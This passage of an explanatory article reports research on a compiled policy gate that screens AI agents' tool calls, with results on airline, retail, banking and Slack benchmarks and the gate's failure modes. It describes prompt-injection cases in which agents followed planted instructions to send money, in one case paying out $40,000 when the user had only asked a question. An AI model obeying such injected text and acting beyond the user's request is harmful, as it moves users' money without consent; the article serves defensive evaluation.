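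Yu and colleagues tested the gate mainly with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because a gate judged by its own rules will always appear to work.

| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail changes that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
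| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking tasks completed without attacks | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack tasks completed without attacks | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Airline violations fell so much partly because the agent made a third as many changes, but it also completed more tasks. The Slack result is much worse because the gate let the agent write only to people, channels and links that the user had named. But Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article a colleague posted.

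None of the 288 attack cases in the banking test succeeded. If the cases were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%. But they came from combining 16 user tasks with nine attack goals and running each combination twice. If the repeat runs added no information, the limit would be 2.1%. If only the 16 tasks were independent, it would be 17%.

### Where a verified gate still goes wrong

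The banking policy allowed payments to anyone the user had named or previously dealt with. In 8 of the 288 cases, the agent followed a planted instruction to send money but sent it to somebody already in the account's history. The gate allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases. In one of those, the user had only asked a question, but the agent paid out $40,000 in four instalments. The policy also banned changes that the user hadn't asked for, but the gate failed to enforce this because it treated any payment to somebody in the history as requested.

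The opposite error also occurred. Under the airline's policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights but can change cabin. The compiled rule blocked cabin changes too. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so when the researchers compared them with the gate on recorded conversations, the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals. A separate check isn't fully independent if its author misreads the policy in the same way.

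Missing rules can go unnoticed in the same way. The retail violation rate under the gate was 3.3% when first measured with the handwritten rules. An audit then found two clauses that those rules didn't cover properly. The gate had no rules for them either, and adding them to the measurement raised the rate to 6.9%.

Benchmarks can also count blocked attacks as successful. AgentDojo recorded 11 successful attacks on the Llama agent in Slack, although the gate had refused every malicious call. The scoring for that task counted the calls the agent requested, whether or not they ran.

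Yu and colleagues catch some bad rules by replaying them on old conversations. For example, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations the agent had completed successfully.

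The shop could do the same before changing `refund_order`. At 50 genuine refunds a day, it has about 1,500 from the past month. If a new rule would have refused 300 of them, someone should find out why before the rule goes live. The shop could also replay the refunds that later turned out to be fraudulent and count how many the new rule would still have allowed.
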